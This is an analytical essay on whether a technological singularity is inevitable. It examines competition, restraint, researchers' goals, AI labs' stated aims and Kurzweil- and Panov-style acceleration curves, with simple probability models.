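Natural selection may provide a reason to expect competition wherever intelligence evolves. Vinge traces the human tendency to see competition as deadly to millions of years of evolution, and suggests that a creature designed from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". On any planet with natural selection, organisms that lose the contest for food, space or mates leave fewer descendants, so a species that builds computers there will descend mostly from organisms that competed successfully.

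That guarantees that the species' ancestors competed, but not that those who later control its technology will. Organisms can also compete by cooperating. Vinge mentions the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that mutualism, a partnership from which both organisms benefit, is a major driving force in evolution. Worker ants mostly cooperate within a colony, even though colonies fight one another. If a technological species lived as a single colony covering its planet, it would have nobody left to race against, even if its ancestors had fought for millions of years.

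Vinge's argument depends on a political situation that Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" describes well. In that condition, states cannot watch their people closely enough to stop every small group from breaking the law. No authority can reliably settle disputes between states when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and many act largely out of self-interest. Bostrom introduced the term to ask whether some future invention could devastate civilisation, but these are also the conditions in which a ban is most likely to leave the technology for someone else to develop.

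A ban is much more likely to be broken when there are many possible builders. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of breaking it, independently of the others. With five builders, the chance that at least one breaks it within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 200, it is about 87%.

In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that discovered this could close every university physics department and still fail to keep the secret, because some of the dismissed researchers would work out what it was hiding and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The case for inevitability is therefore much stronger if a superintelligence can run on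 ordinary computers than if building one takes a huge industrial effort.

The argument fails most clearly on a planet with a single ruler. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. If a species formed a singleton before it could build a superintelligence, banning superintelligence would not give a rival an advantage. The singleton might still build one out of curiosity or to cure diseases, but not because of pressure from rivals. The same would be true of a solitary intelligence, such as one organism that covered a whole planet.

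Natural selection does not rule out a solitary intelligence. Selection works on populations, so its ancestors could not have been solitary, but it could be the last survivor of a long contest or the result of a merger. It might inherit a strong drive to expand, which might lead it to improve its own mind, but it would not have to fear that a neighbour would do so first. It might worry about rivals around other stars, but rivals it had not detected would be a weak reason to hurry.

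Nobody knows how common such planets are. They may be rare among planets with computers, because rivalry often speeds up invention and a species that united early might take much longer to develop advanced technology. But a species could also unite after inventing computers and before it could build a superintelligence. We can't tell from human history so far how often that happens.

### A singularity unless something prevents it

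Someone who doubts that competition always wins can still hold that a singularity is the default, meaning that it will happen unless something stops it. Chalmers makes this kind of qualification with the phrase "absent defeaters". He reasons that anyone able to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so he divides defeaters into "situational" ones, such as a war or a shortage of resources, and "motivational" ones, which depend on what people or machines want.

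Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when some resource runs short, but he expects the energy supply to last for many generations of improving machines. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. He suggests that most people might not want to go ahead as the singularity draws closer. Governments might also prevent it by legal, financial or military means, although he is not sure that they could do so indefinitely.

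This puts Chalmers at odds with Vinge, who thought that fear would make no difference because competition would supply all the motivation needed. Chalmers also suggests that, even if humans compete to build them, machines more intelligent than people might decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realised that being surpassed was against their interests. One could reply that a single machine with a strong desire to create something greater would be enough. Chalmers accepts that it may well be, if that machine is the first of its kind. If it comes later, existing machines might be able to stop it.

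*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a broader reason to expect a singularity by default. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that, unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. Funding choices would affect only the timing. If nobody pursues a capability directly, people may reach it by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture does not require history to follow a fixed path, and Bostrom allows that a rerun of human history might have had a slow trickle of inventions instead of an industrial revolution.

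Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or people might leave a feasible capability undeveloped for ever while continuing with the rest of science, as they would under a permanent ban aimed only at superintelligence. Even if the conjecture is true, a species might learn how to build a superintelligence and never do so. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that a lasting civilisation would become able to cause a singularity, but it does not rule out a motivational defeater.

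But he gives reasons to doubt that people would hold back permanently. Enough of them would have to turn against technological progress despite its present momentum. Their decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years or more. Anything powerful enough to achieve this, such as mind control or intensive global surveillance, might also change human life so much that the result would count as "posthuman".

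The last of these difficulties matters less for the singularity than for Bostrom's own question of whether the human condition could stay roughly as it is. His posthuman condition is broader than Vinge's singularity, since very long lifespans or an enormous population could be enough for it. A planet under constant surveillance might therefore be posthuman in Bostrom's sense without any greater-than-human intelligence.

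### Yudkowsky's two stable states

In the 1999 reply to Burkhead, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that without a singularity, somebody would eventually blow up the planet. Yudkowsky saw "no realistic stable states except those two". A state is stable if a civilisation that enters it stays there. On this view, today's civilisation is unstable because it always has some chance of ending up in either one.

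One can express this as a contest between yearly risks. Let s be the chance of a singularity in a given year and d the chance of destruction, and suppose that both stay constant and that at most one of these events happens in any year. The probability that neither happens in a year is q = 1 − s − d. A singularity can come first by happening in the first year, or in the second after a year in which nothing happened, and so on:

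s + qs + q²s + … = s/(1 − q) = s/(s + d)

If the civilisation also has a chance r of entering lasting restraint, in which it never builds a superintelligence, the probability that a singularity comes first falls to s/(s + d + r). All the figures in this table are invented.

| Yearly chance of singularity (s) | Yearly chance of destruction (d) | Yearly chance of lasting restraint (r) | Singularity first | Destruction first | Restraint first |
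|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0 | 67% | 33% | 0 |

The probability of each outcome depends only on the ratios between the chances. If all the chances were ten times smaller, the outcomes would be just as likely but would take ten times as long to arrive. In the third row, people have slowed work on AI without making the world any safer or finding a way to stop for good. This makes a singularity less likely only because it gives destruction more time to happen first.

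Restraint has to last for r to matter. Suppose that a civilisation under a ban has a 1% chance each year of returning to the race and still has a 0.5% yearly risk of destruction. Two in three bans would then collapse before the civilisation was destroyed. With the other figures from the second row, the chance of an eventual singularity would rise from 57% to about 71%.

Bostrom makes a similar point about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. If each cycle offers a chance of escape, the pattern will end "with probability one" unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. The same mathematics applies to a ban. A ban with a constant 10% chance of failing per century has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 5,000 years. But if the chance is 10% in the first century and halves each century after that, the ban has about an 81% chance of never failing. Complete stasis would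 be a third stable state, though an unattractive one. Bostrom thinks it could last longer than a cycle of collapses, for example under a very stable political system that used surveillance and population control to preserve the status quo.

Treating the risks as constant is a considerable simplification. The chance of a singularity presumably rises as technology improves, and the chance of restraint might rise too if the danger became more obvious. Bostrom mentions that the risk of extinction might fall once people have settled other planets. If it fell fast enough, a civilisation could survive indefinitely without a singularity, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation. If a singularity is impossible, s is zero and competition makes no difference.

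If a singularity is possible, the dispute is mainly about whether r is zero. Yudkowsky's and Vinge's claims imply that it is, while Chalmers's view that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind suggests that it is not. Competition is a good reason to expect a low r where there are many possible builders who cannot check on one another, but r could be much higher on a planet with only a few builders or a single government. If all civilisations had the same yearly chances, at least nine in ten would reach a singularity only if d and r together were no more than a ninth of s. With s at 2%, that limit is about 0.22%, so the 0.5% risk of destruction in the table would be too high even if no civilisation ever chose restraint.

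## The view that a singularity depends on what researchers aim for

On this third view, a superintelligence is a design target that somebody has to choose, pay for and keep working on for years. A civilisation with equally good scientists and engineers could spend the same effort on other machines without giving up computers, or even AI. Competition makes people work harder for what they already want. Two countries that both want a superintelligence may race to build one, but in a civilisation that wanted something else from its computers, countries would race to build that instead. This view fits Hacking's idea that a result can be inevitable once people ask a question, although they never had to ask it.

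The journalist Garrison Lovely argued for this view in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb. Lovely replied that technology happens "because people make it happen". One of his examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The computing power needed to train it had existed for more than a decade by then, but people didn't know whether training such a model was worthwhile.

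Barnett and colleagues use a similar example to argue the opposite. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power for GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model just two years later. Both examples can be right. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company became convinced around 2017 that more computing power reliably produces better AI. A feasible model could go unbuilt for ten years before anyone was convinced of this, but the gap was much shorter afterwards. So people need a reason to try, but one well-funded group with such a reason may be enough, and a ten-year delay matters little to a civilisation that lasts for thousands of years.

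Lovely accepts that nobody can know whether people will eventually build AGI if humanity survives for many millennia. He disputes the claim that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile, and he thinks it matters a great deal whether AGI takes five years, 20 or 100. He is therefore denying that AGI is inevitable within a particular time. The stronger claim that a technological species might never build a superintelligence, simply because it was busy with other things, needs more support than he gives it.

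### The atomic bomb as a test case

Lovely calls the creation of nuclear weapons in 1945 "a highly contingent and unlikely outcome", which he attributes to a mistaken American belief that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who said it was "not clear to me when or possibly even if" anyone would have built them without the American wartime project.

Zelikow's remark is more cautious than the claim it is meant to support. It expresses uncertainty about what would have happened without the wartime project, but it does not imply that the project was unlikely or mention fear of Germany. One could agree with Zelikow and still think that a rich country at war was quite likely to build the bomb.

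Fear did play a large part on both sides at the start. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German government was in no hurry to exploit nuclear fission, although German scientists had discovered it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later said that the government's attitude changed when it heard that the American military was funding atomic research, but the American government had set aside no money for a bomb before the war. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, but the Americans did not know this and continued their own.

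A project that begins in response to a particular fear can continue after that fear is gone. Fear of Germany explains why the atomic bomb project began better than how it ended. Arjun Makhijani points out that it was clear by late 1944 that Germany was not an atomic threat, but the work continued and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. By then it had built enormous factories and had a new enemy in mind for the bombs.

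Ord (2022) describes the bomb as "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers in the war attempted it. That counts against Lovely's reading, since the idea occurred to five governments, not just one. But only the United States decided to fund a full-scale production programme during the war, after Roosevelt brought in the Army Corps of Engineers in mid-1942. The five attempts were also not independent, because all five governments were fighting the same war. The Soviet test of 1949 does not settle the matter either, because Soviet scientists knew by then that a bomb would work and had stolen details of the American design.

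The example therefore supports a moderate version of Lovely's view. Even when the knowledge needed for a technology is widespread, whether the technology exists at a particular date can depend on one expensive decision. The example is less useful for judging whether the same decision is still open for AI, because several companies are already paying for the expensive stage.

### How AGI became the goal

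*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that keep researchers from setting good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse. Two of the traps, poor scientific practice and the exclusion of outsiders, mainly concern the quality of the work. The other four concern whether the field ever freely chose AGI as its goal.

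They use the term "Goal Lottery" for cases where researchers adopt a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, although its merits do not justify it. Part of the background is the "hardware lottery" described by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, revived in the 2010s largely because chips that do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. Researchers had neglected the approach for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by human specialists. If circumstances can decide a field's methods, they can also decide its goals.

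The Illusion of Consensus arises when people use the same word for different goals. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet the second definition with a very popular product that was bad at most jobs. People who believe they agree on a goal have little reason to discuss whether to pursue it.

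Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical judgements. Calling a system intelligent, for example, partly means judging which abilities are worth having. Somebody decides what counts as a step forward in a field, but anyone who overlooks that judgement may think researchers just discover the next step.

Generality Debt arises when researchers promise that a system will be able to do anything, and so put off deciding what it is for. It resembles the debt that programmers build up when they postpone necessary work on their code. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data unlike its training data. A research programme could pursue some of these and ignore others.

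Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose pluralism as the remedy, with many specific goals and a more even division of computing power among them. They admit that they cannot rule out the objection that better definitions of AGI would be enough. But people often adopt AGI as a goal precisely because they want one vision to unite the field, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that this conflicts with pluralism however well anyone defines the term.

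This argument is mainly about what researchers should do, and as evidence about contingency it supports both sides. If the goal arose by luck, it could easily have been different, but then nobody exactly chose it, and chance might produce it again. If it arose from incentives, how contingent it is depends largely on how widespread those incentives are. Any society that pays people to work has a reason to want machines that do the work for less, so incentives may favour something like AGI wherever there are wages.

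### Other things to aim for

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticised what it called "actually existing AI", the programme shared by OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, and described an alternative. The paper argued that this programme aims to surpass human abilities and make machines independent of human input, and that it therefore concentrates money and decisions in a few hands. For example, Microsoft had put a billion dollars into OpenAI in a single year, when the company had about 150 employees.

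Their alternative is technology that helps people to think and work together. In their view, its successes include personal computers, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's use of online platforms for public decisions. These examples show that the alternative is realistic. The same civilisation, often with the same engineers, produced both kinds of technology.

Siddarth and colleagues also use economic history to argue that technology can change direction. Between 1947 and 1987, new technology in the United States replaced workers in some tasks but created new tasks for them at about the same rate, so labour's share of income held steady. After that, technology replaced workers faster and created new tasks more slowly. The direction of technical change was one of several influences on labour's share, and the evidence concerns wages, so it does not show whether an economy can continue indefinitely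 without making machines more intelligent than people. It does suggest that the balance between replacing people and helping them is not fixed.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre is more exact about what to build and what to avoid in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy (the ability to act without human direction), generality (the range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). AGI, as pursued today, would combine all three at a high level. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people should instead build systems that lack a high level of at least one.

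A system with only one of the properties causes the fewest problems. An automatic bidder in online auctions is autonomous, but it can do just one simple thing. A small language model can discuss almost any subject, but it is not very capable and does not act by itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is extremely good within a narrow domain. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. One example is an "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action.

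Aguirre calls all of these "Tool AI". He claims only that they are not inherently unsafe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. For systems that act with some independence, he wants developers to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous equipment. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. But he expects people to lose "surprisingly little" by not building AGI, because a physicist with excellent tools does not need the tool to be a physicist as well. People could also build AGI later, once they knew how to do it safely, whereas a disastrous AGI might leave no second chance.

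The scheme is useful because it replaces a single path of progress with three directions in which a system can improve. A civilisation could go a long way in two of them without producing a machine that would take over as the source of progress. But the third property may be easy to add to a system that has the other two. Someone with a general, highly intelligent oracle can write a short program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. If the oracle is good enough, that program is an agent. Aguirre suggests building powerful systems from separate components, none of them close to AGI, with people in control of the whole. Keeping people in control would take continual effort if removing them made the system faster.

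Aguirre seems to expect this. In his conclusion, *The choice before us*, he calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate", but he also thinks that the present course will lead to dangerously powerful machines within years unless it changes or meets an unexpected obstacle. He proposes "hard, global limits" to prevent this. People need such limits only if something is pushing them to build these machines. If superintelligence were merely one research goal among many, it would be enough for researchers to lose interest in it.

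Some alternatives to AGI would also lead to a singularity. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose that AI should get better at doing research with people instead of learning to improve itself alone. They consider this safer and easier to achieve. But their aim is a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines together. If that partnership became far more intelligent than any human and took over as the source of progress, it would meet Vinge's definition just as a machine working alone would.

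### What the laboratories are aiming for

OpenAI's aims have shifted since its 2018 charter. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI and more on distributing its technology widely. But OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and *Our principles* adds the goal of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.

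Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also wrote that automating everything "is not the future we want", and that people should go on deciding what is worth doing. This is compatible with the three goals, but an automated researcher that takes its goals from people could still design a successor far more intelligent than they are. The first goal is therefore very close to the process Good described, whatever Altman and Pachocki want from the rest of the economy.

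In autumn 2025, OpenAI also set target dates for building an automated "research intern" (September 2026) and a true automated AI researcher (March 2028), and warned that it might fail completely. On 6 September 2026, it declared in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That much supervision is roughly what one would expect an intern to need. The second target still stands, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

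Building such a system is a distinct project with its own staff. OpenAI has a Recursive Self-Improvement team, and its job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes a role helping to automate real research and train models "to develop missing capabilities". Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but that this has a lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated work on AI safety are more urgent. This is good evidence for the research-goals view, because a laboratory compared two feasible aims and put its effort into one.

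Pachocki's reason, though, comes from the argument about competition. OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research. He adds that he does not necessarily think the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate, and that everyone needs to make "a conscious choice on how to proceed". OpenAI likewise says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue, yet the company is working towards it, partly because others might do it first.

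Anthropic, one of its main rivals, is similarly handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, as *When AI builds itself* explains. Anthropic's paper describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Scientific American reports that the company also floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It is hard to maintain that no alternative is conceivable when the builders themselves deny that the result is inevitable. But each company can choose much less alone than all of them could together.

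Even if they all abandoned the aim, they would still own the computers. In August 2026 OpenAI placed new security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced class of model. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra models fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, it will naturally shift to others. People who gave up on superintelligence would presumably use their chips to develop other kinds of AI. There are three reasons to think that this work might produce a superintelligence anyway.

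### Superhuman intelligence that nobody set out to build

The first reason comes from Vinge's list of four routes, two of which use ordinary networks and interfaces. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it was advancing "very naturally", mostly without its developers recognising it as such. He argued that whenever people get better access to information or communicate better, they gain something over natural intelligence. He thought it very likely that this route was much easier than pure AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested that the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else. On this account, a civilisation that took Siddarth and colleagues' advice and devoted itself to human cooperation would still be moving towards a singularity.

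Events since 1993 give this route little support. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. If so, superhuman intelligence of a kind existed then, and it did not lead to runaway self-improvement. The internet has since connected billions of people without becoming superhumanly intelligent. A well-equipped group can know far more than any of its members, but as long as its ideas have to pass through human brains, they limit how fast the group can improve itself.

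Vinge also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. The former world champion Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat the best programs playing alone. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Amplification can therefore gradually turn into AI as the machine's share of the thinking grows, and a civilisation might reach superhuman machines this way while intending only to help people. But chess programs are narrow, and getting better at chess has not made them better at designing computers. To matter for a singularity, the same shift would have to happen in research and engineering.

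Vinge thought that even people working on AI might be taken by surprise, and imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". Pachocki's description of modern AI makes this plausible. He says that AI is "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and are sometimes surprised by the result. Still, developers rarely pay for so much computing power without hoping for a more capable system, even though they may not know which abilities a training run will produce.

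### Why tools might turn into agents

The second reason, given by Barnett and colleagues, is that the choice between tools that help people and agents that replace them is a false one. They compare giving a human cleaner a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools are, each room still needs a person, whereas a manufacturer could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job. They accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but expect it to replace them fully in the long run.

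The argument works well against the hope that people will always have a role in every task. It works less well against Aguirre, because a cleaning robot has to be autonomous and fairly competent but doesn't need to be general. An economy could use a million kinds of specialised robot, none of which could do any other job. In Aguirre's terms, Barnett and colleagues have shown that autonomy is profitable, but they would have to show separately that combining it with generality and superhuman intelligence is profitable too.

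Comparing development costs is the most likely way to show this. Suppose an economy has 1,000 kinds of job and a specialised agent for each would cost $100 million to develop, to use invented figures. The full set would cost $100 billion. A single general agent that could learn all the jobs would be a better investment at $30 billion, but not at $300 billion. Which option is better depends on how hard generality is to achieve, and that is a fact about the technology, whatever anyone hopes to create.

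Even a general agent only needs to match the workers it replaces. Someone who wants clean rooms gains nothing from a robot that understands physics better than any physicist. The demand for greater-than-human intelligence comes from jobs in which better thinking keeps improving the results, such as drug discovery, investment, warfare and AI research itself. Human societies have all of these jobs, though AI research is recent. The commercial argument is strongest if customers in those fields would rather have a system that works alone than one that advises them. OpenAI's figures on interventions suggest that they cannot yet have a system that works alone, at least for difficult research.

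### Specialised abilities from general training

The third reason concerns the trade-offs of generality. DeepMind built AlphaGo to play one game, but developers now train models that can do many kinds of work. Pachocki writes that reasoning language models can operate computers and carry out research projects, and are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems. Suppose a model of this kind also came to design proteins better than the specialised software biologists use.

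Such a model would weaken Aguirre's suggestion that narrow systems can provide most of what people want. He is right that some of the most capable systems have been narrow. But if general training comes to match specialised training in one field after another, a biologist who cares only about proteins will pay for a general model because it is the best protein designer available. Thousands of customers with narrow aims could then finance a general intelligence that none of them asked for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could still recommend many specific goals, but the same general system might serve all of them.

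However, the imagined case does not show that superintelligence could arise as a by-product of other work. The developer deliberately builds a general model, which turns out to be able to design proteins, so a general aim produces a specialised ability. Superintelligence would be a by-product only if work on specialised aims led to a general intelligence. At most, such a case could show that general models may become the cheapest way to achieve narrow aims, which would give people with those aims a reason to build them.

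Pachocki's remark about mathematics also supports this view. If more focus would make a model better at mathematical research, its abilities depend partly on what its developers choose to train. General training may improve every ability somewhat but still leave a gap that only deliberate work can close.

### An aim or a by-product

The dispute comes down to whether a superintelligence would still arrive if nobody sought it. Let a be the probability that some group with enough resources seeks one during a civilisation's lifetime. Let p be the probability that one arrives if somebody seeks it, and q the probability that one arrives if nobody does. The total probability is then:

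ap + (1 − a)q

Here are three invented cases.

| Somebody seeks it (a) | It arrives if sought (p) | It arrives if unsought (q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 5% | 28% |
| 30% | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 76% |

With the figures in the first row, superintelligence depends heavily on people's aims, and most civilisations never develop it. In the second row, aims hardly matter, because work on other things leads to nearly the same result. The third row has the same low q as the first, so superintelligence almost never arrives by accident, but nearly every civilisation contains somebody who wants it. Superintelligence is then contingent upon an aim, in Beatty's sense, but not especially contingent per se. Showing that a singularity could easily fail to happen therefore requires showing both that it needs a deliberate project and that many civilisations would never start one.

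Earth is a single case in which people did adopt the aim, so it provides little evidence about a and no direct measurement of q. The best available evidence about q is how far products made for other purposes go toward automating AI research. Coding agents, for example, are sold to programmers of every kind, and OpenAI's researchers now use them every day to write code and run experiments. A company that wanted only to sell programming tools would have built a good part of an automated AI researcher without meaning to. But high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's researchers get from their agents, and OpenAI has assigned a team to supply the missing abilities. If commercial products acquire those abilities without such a team, q is probably high. Superintelligence is more likely to need people who want it if the abilities appear only where someone has developed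 them to automate AI research.

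## Does the historical record show a law of acceleration?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that progress has sped up by the same rule for billions of years. If so, the rule applied long before there were researchers, and their aims may matter little to where progress leads. Much of his evidence consists of charts of turning points, from the first cells to computers, with ever shorter gaps between them.

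One of these charts uses a list of 27 milestones compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis and reprinted in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018). The list begins with the Milky Way 10 billion years ago and the origin of life 4 billion years ago. It dates the first stone tools to 2.2 million years before 2000, farming to 11,000, the industrial revolution to 225 and the internet to 5. Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the earlier one happened, using logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by ten. The points lie close to a straight line.

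Kurzweil also plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. He estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

### What the growth equations assume

Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a given sum of money buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

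V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, so knowledge grows exponentially.

Simple exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in Kurzweil's data the doubling time got shorter. He therefore adds that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially, which makes the growth "double exponential". Knowledge grows extremely fast but is still finite at every date.

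Infinite growth requires a stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows in proportion to some power of itself greater than one.

| Assumption | How knowledge grows |
|---|---|
| dW/dt = W^a, with a below 1 | More slowly than exponentially |
| dW/dt = kW | Exponentially |
| dW/dt = kWe^(ct), because spending also grows exponentially | Double exponentially |
| dW/dt = W^a, with a above 1 | To infinity by a definite date |

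Knowledge can become infinite in a finite time even if the power, a, is only slightly greater than one. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that, in his units, this happens at time 1 if a is 2, at time 10 if a is 1.1, and at time 100 if a is 1.01. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can reach infinity only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

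Kurzweil rejects the infinite case because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential. But his result depends on assuming that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He calls this conservative, since separate innovations usually multiply each other's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that they multiply, so that V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = e^W, and starting from W = 0 the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. So the assumption that Kurzweil considers more realistic leads to the infinite growth he rejects. Something outside the equations would have to stop that growth, and the equations don't determine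 when.

Kurzweil's double exponential implied that in 2023, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data put the actual figure about a hundred times lower. His formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000, so the lower 2023 figure implies a doubling time of about 18 months between those years. Growth was still exponential and very fast, but the doubling time got longer instead of shrinking as his formula predicted.

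### Panov's converging phases

The physicist Alexander Panov turned a different list of milestones into a formula in *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005). He numbered 19 transitions from 0 to 18, starting with the origin of life and ending with the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. If each phase is shorter than the one before by a constant factor α, transition n happens at

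tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here T is the length of the whole period and t* is a limit date that the transitions approach but never reach. Panov's best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and a limit date of 2004 ± 15 years.

There is a limit because the shrinking phases add up to a finite total. If one phase lasts D years, that phase and all later ones together last

D + D/2.67 + D/2.67² + … = D × 2.67/1.67 ≈ 1.6D

Panov's first phase, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, lasted 2.5 billion years. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives 4 billion years, which is about how long ago life began.

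The formula cannot hold up to the limit. The phase from 1830 to 1950 lasted 120 years, and the formula implies that the eleventh phase after it would last less than a day. Panov calls the formula a description of the data and says it cannot support serious predictions about the far future. He takes the limit to mean that a four-billion-year cycle of evolution is nearly over.

Panov did extend the curve backwards, though. If the chemical evolution that led to life followed the same rule, it should have taken five to seven billion years, but on Earth it apparently took less than 0.2 billion. He suggests that it took place mostly on older planets and that life, or its ingredients, then drifted here through space. That may be so, but the curve was still off by a factor of at least 25 outside the period he had fitted, and he needed a second hypothesis to explain the discrepancy.

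Panov's factor is also only an average. If we take the midpoint of each of his date ranges, every phase is shorter than the last, but by a factor that varies from about 1.1 to about 7. The calculated limit therefore depends heavily on the starting phase. Applying the 1.6 rule to the phase from 1830 to 1950 gives a limit of 2022, while the phase from 500 to 1500 gives about 2100. The phase from 750 BC to AD 500 gives about 1250, so a medieval scholar using Panov's factor might have expected history to reach its limit within a lifetime.

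Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, re-estimated the limit for both lists. He plotted how often milestones occur, y, against the time left before the limit, t* − t, and fitted the curve y = C/(t* − t)^β.

| List | C | β | Limit date (t*) | Variation the curve accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 99.89% |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 99.91% |

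When β is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and milestones become twice as frequent each time the remaining time halves. About one occurs per thousand years when 2,000 years remain, and about one per century when 200 remain. Korotayev points out that this is not the exponential growth Kurzweil describes, since an exponential curve never becomes infinite at a particular date. Korotayev's new method also moved Panov's limit by 23 years, more than Panov's margin of error.

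### Who chooses the milestones

Panov admits that there is "no exact method to select biospheric revolutions", his term for the transitions. People know far more about recent centuries than about the Precambrian, so recent events that seem important are easier to find. Korotayev reports that Panov added a transition for 1991 in a Russian version of the list, to mark the collapse of the Communist bloc, which hardly seems comparable in importance to the arrival of oxygen in the atmosphere.

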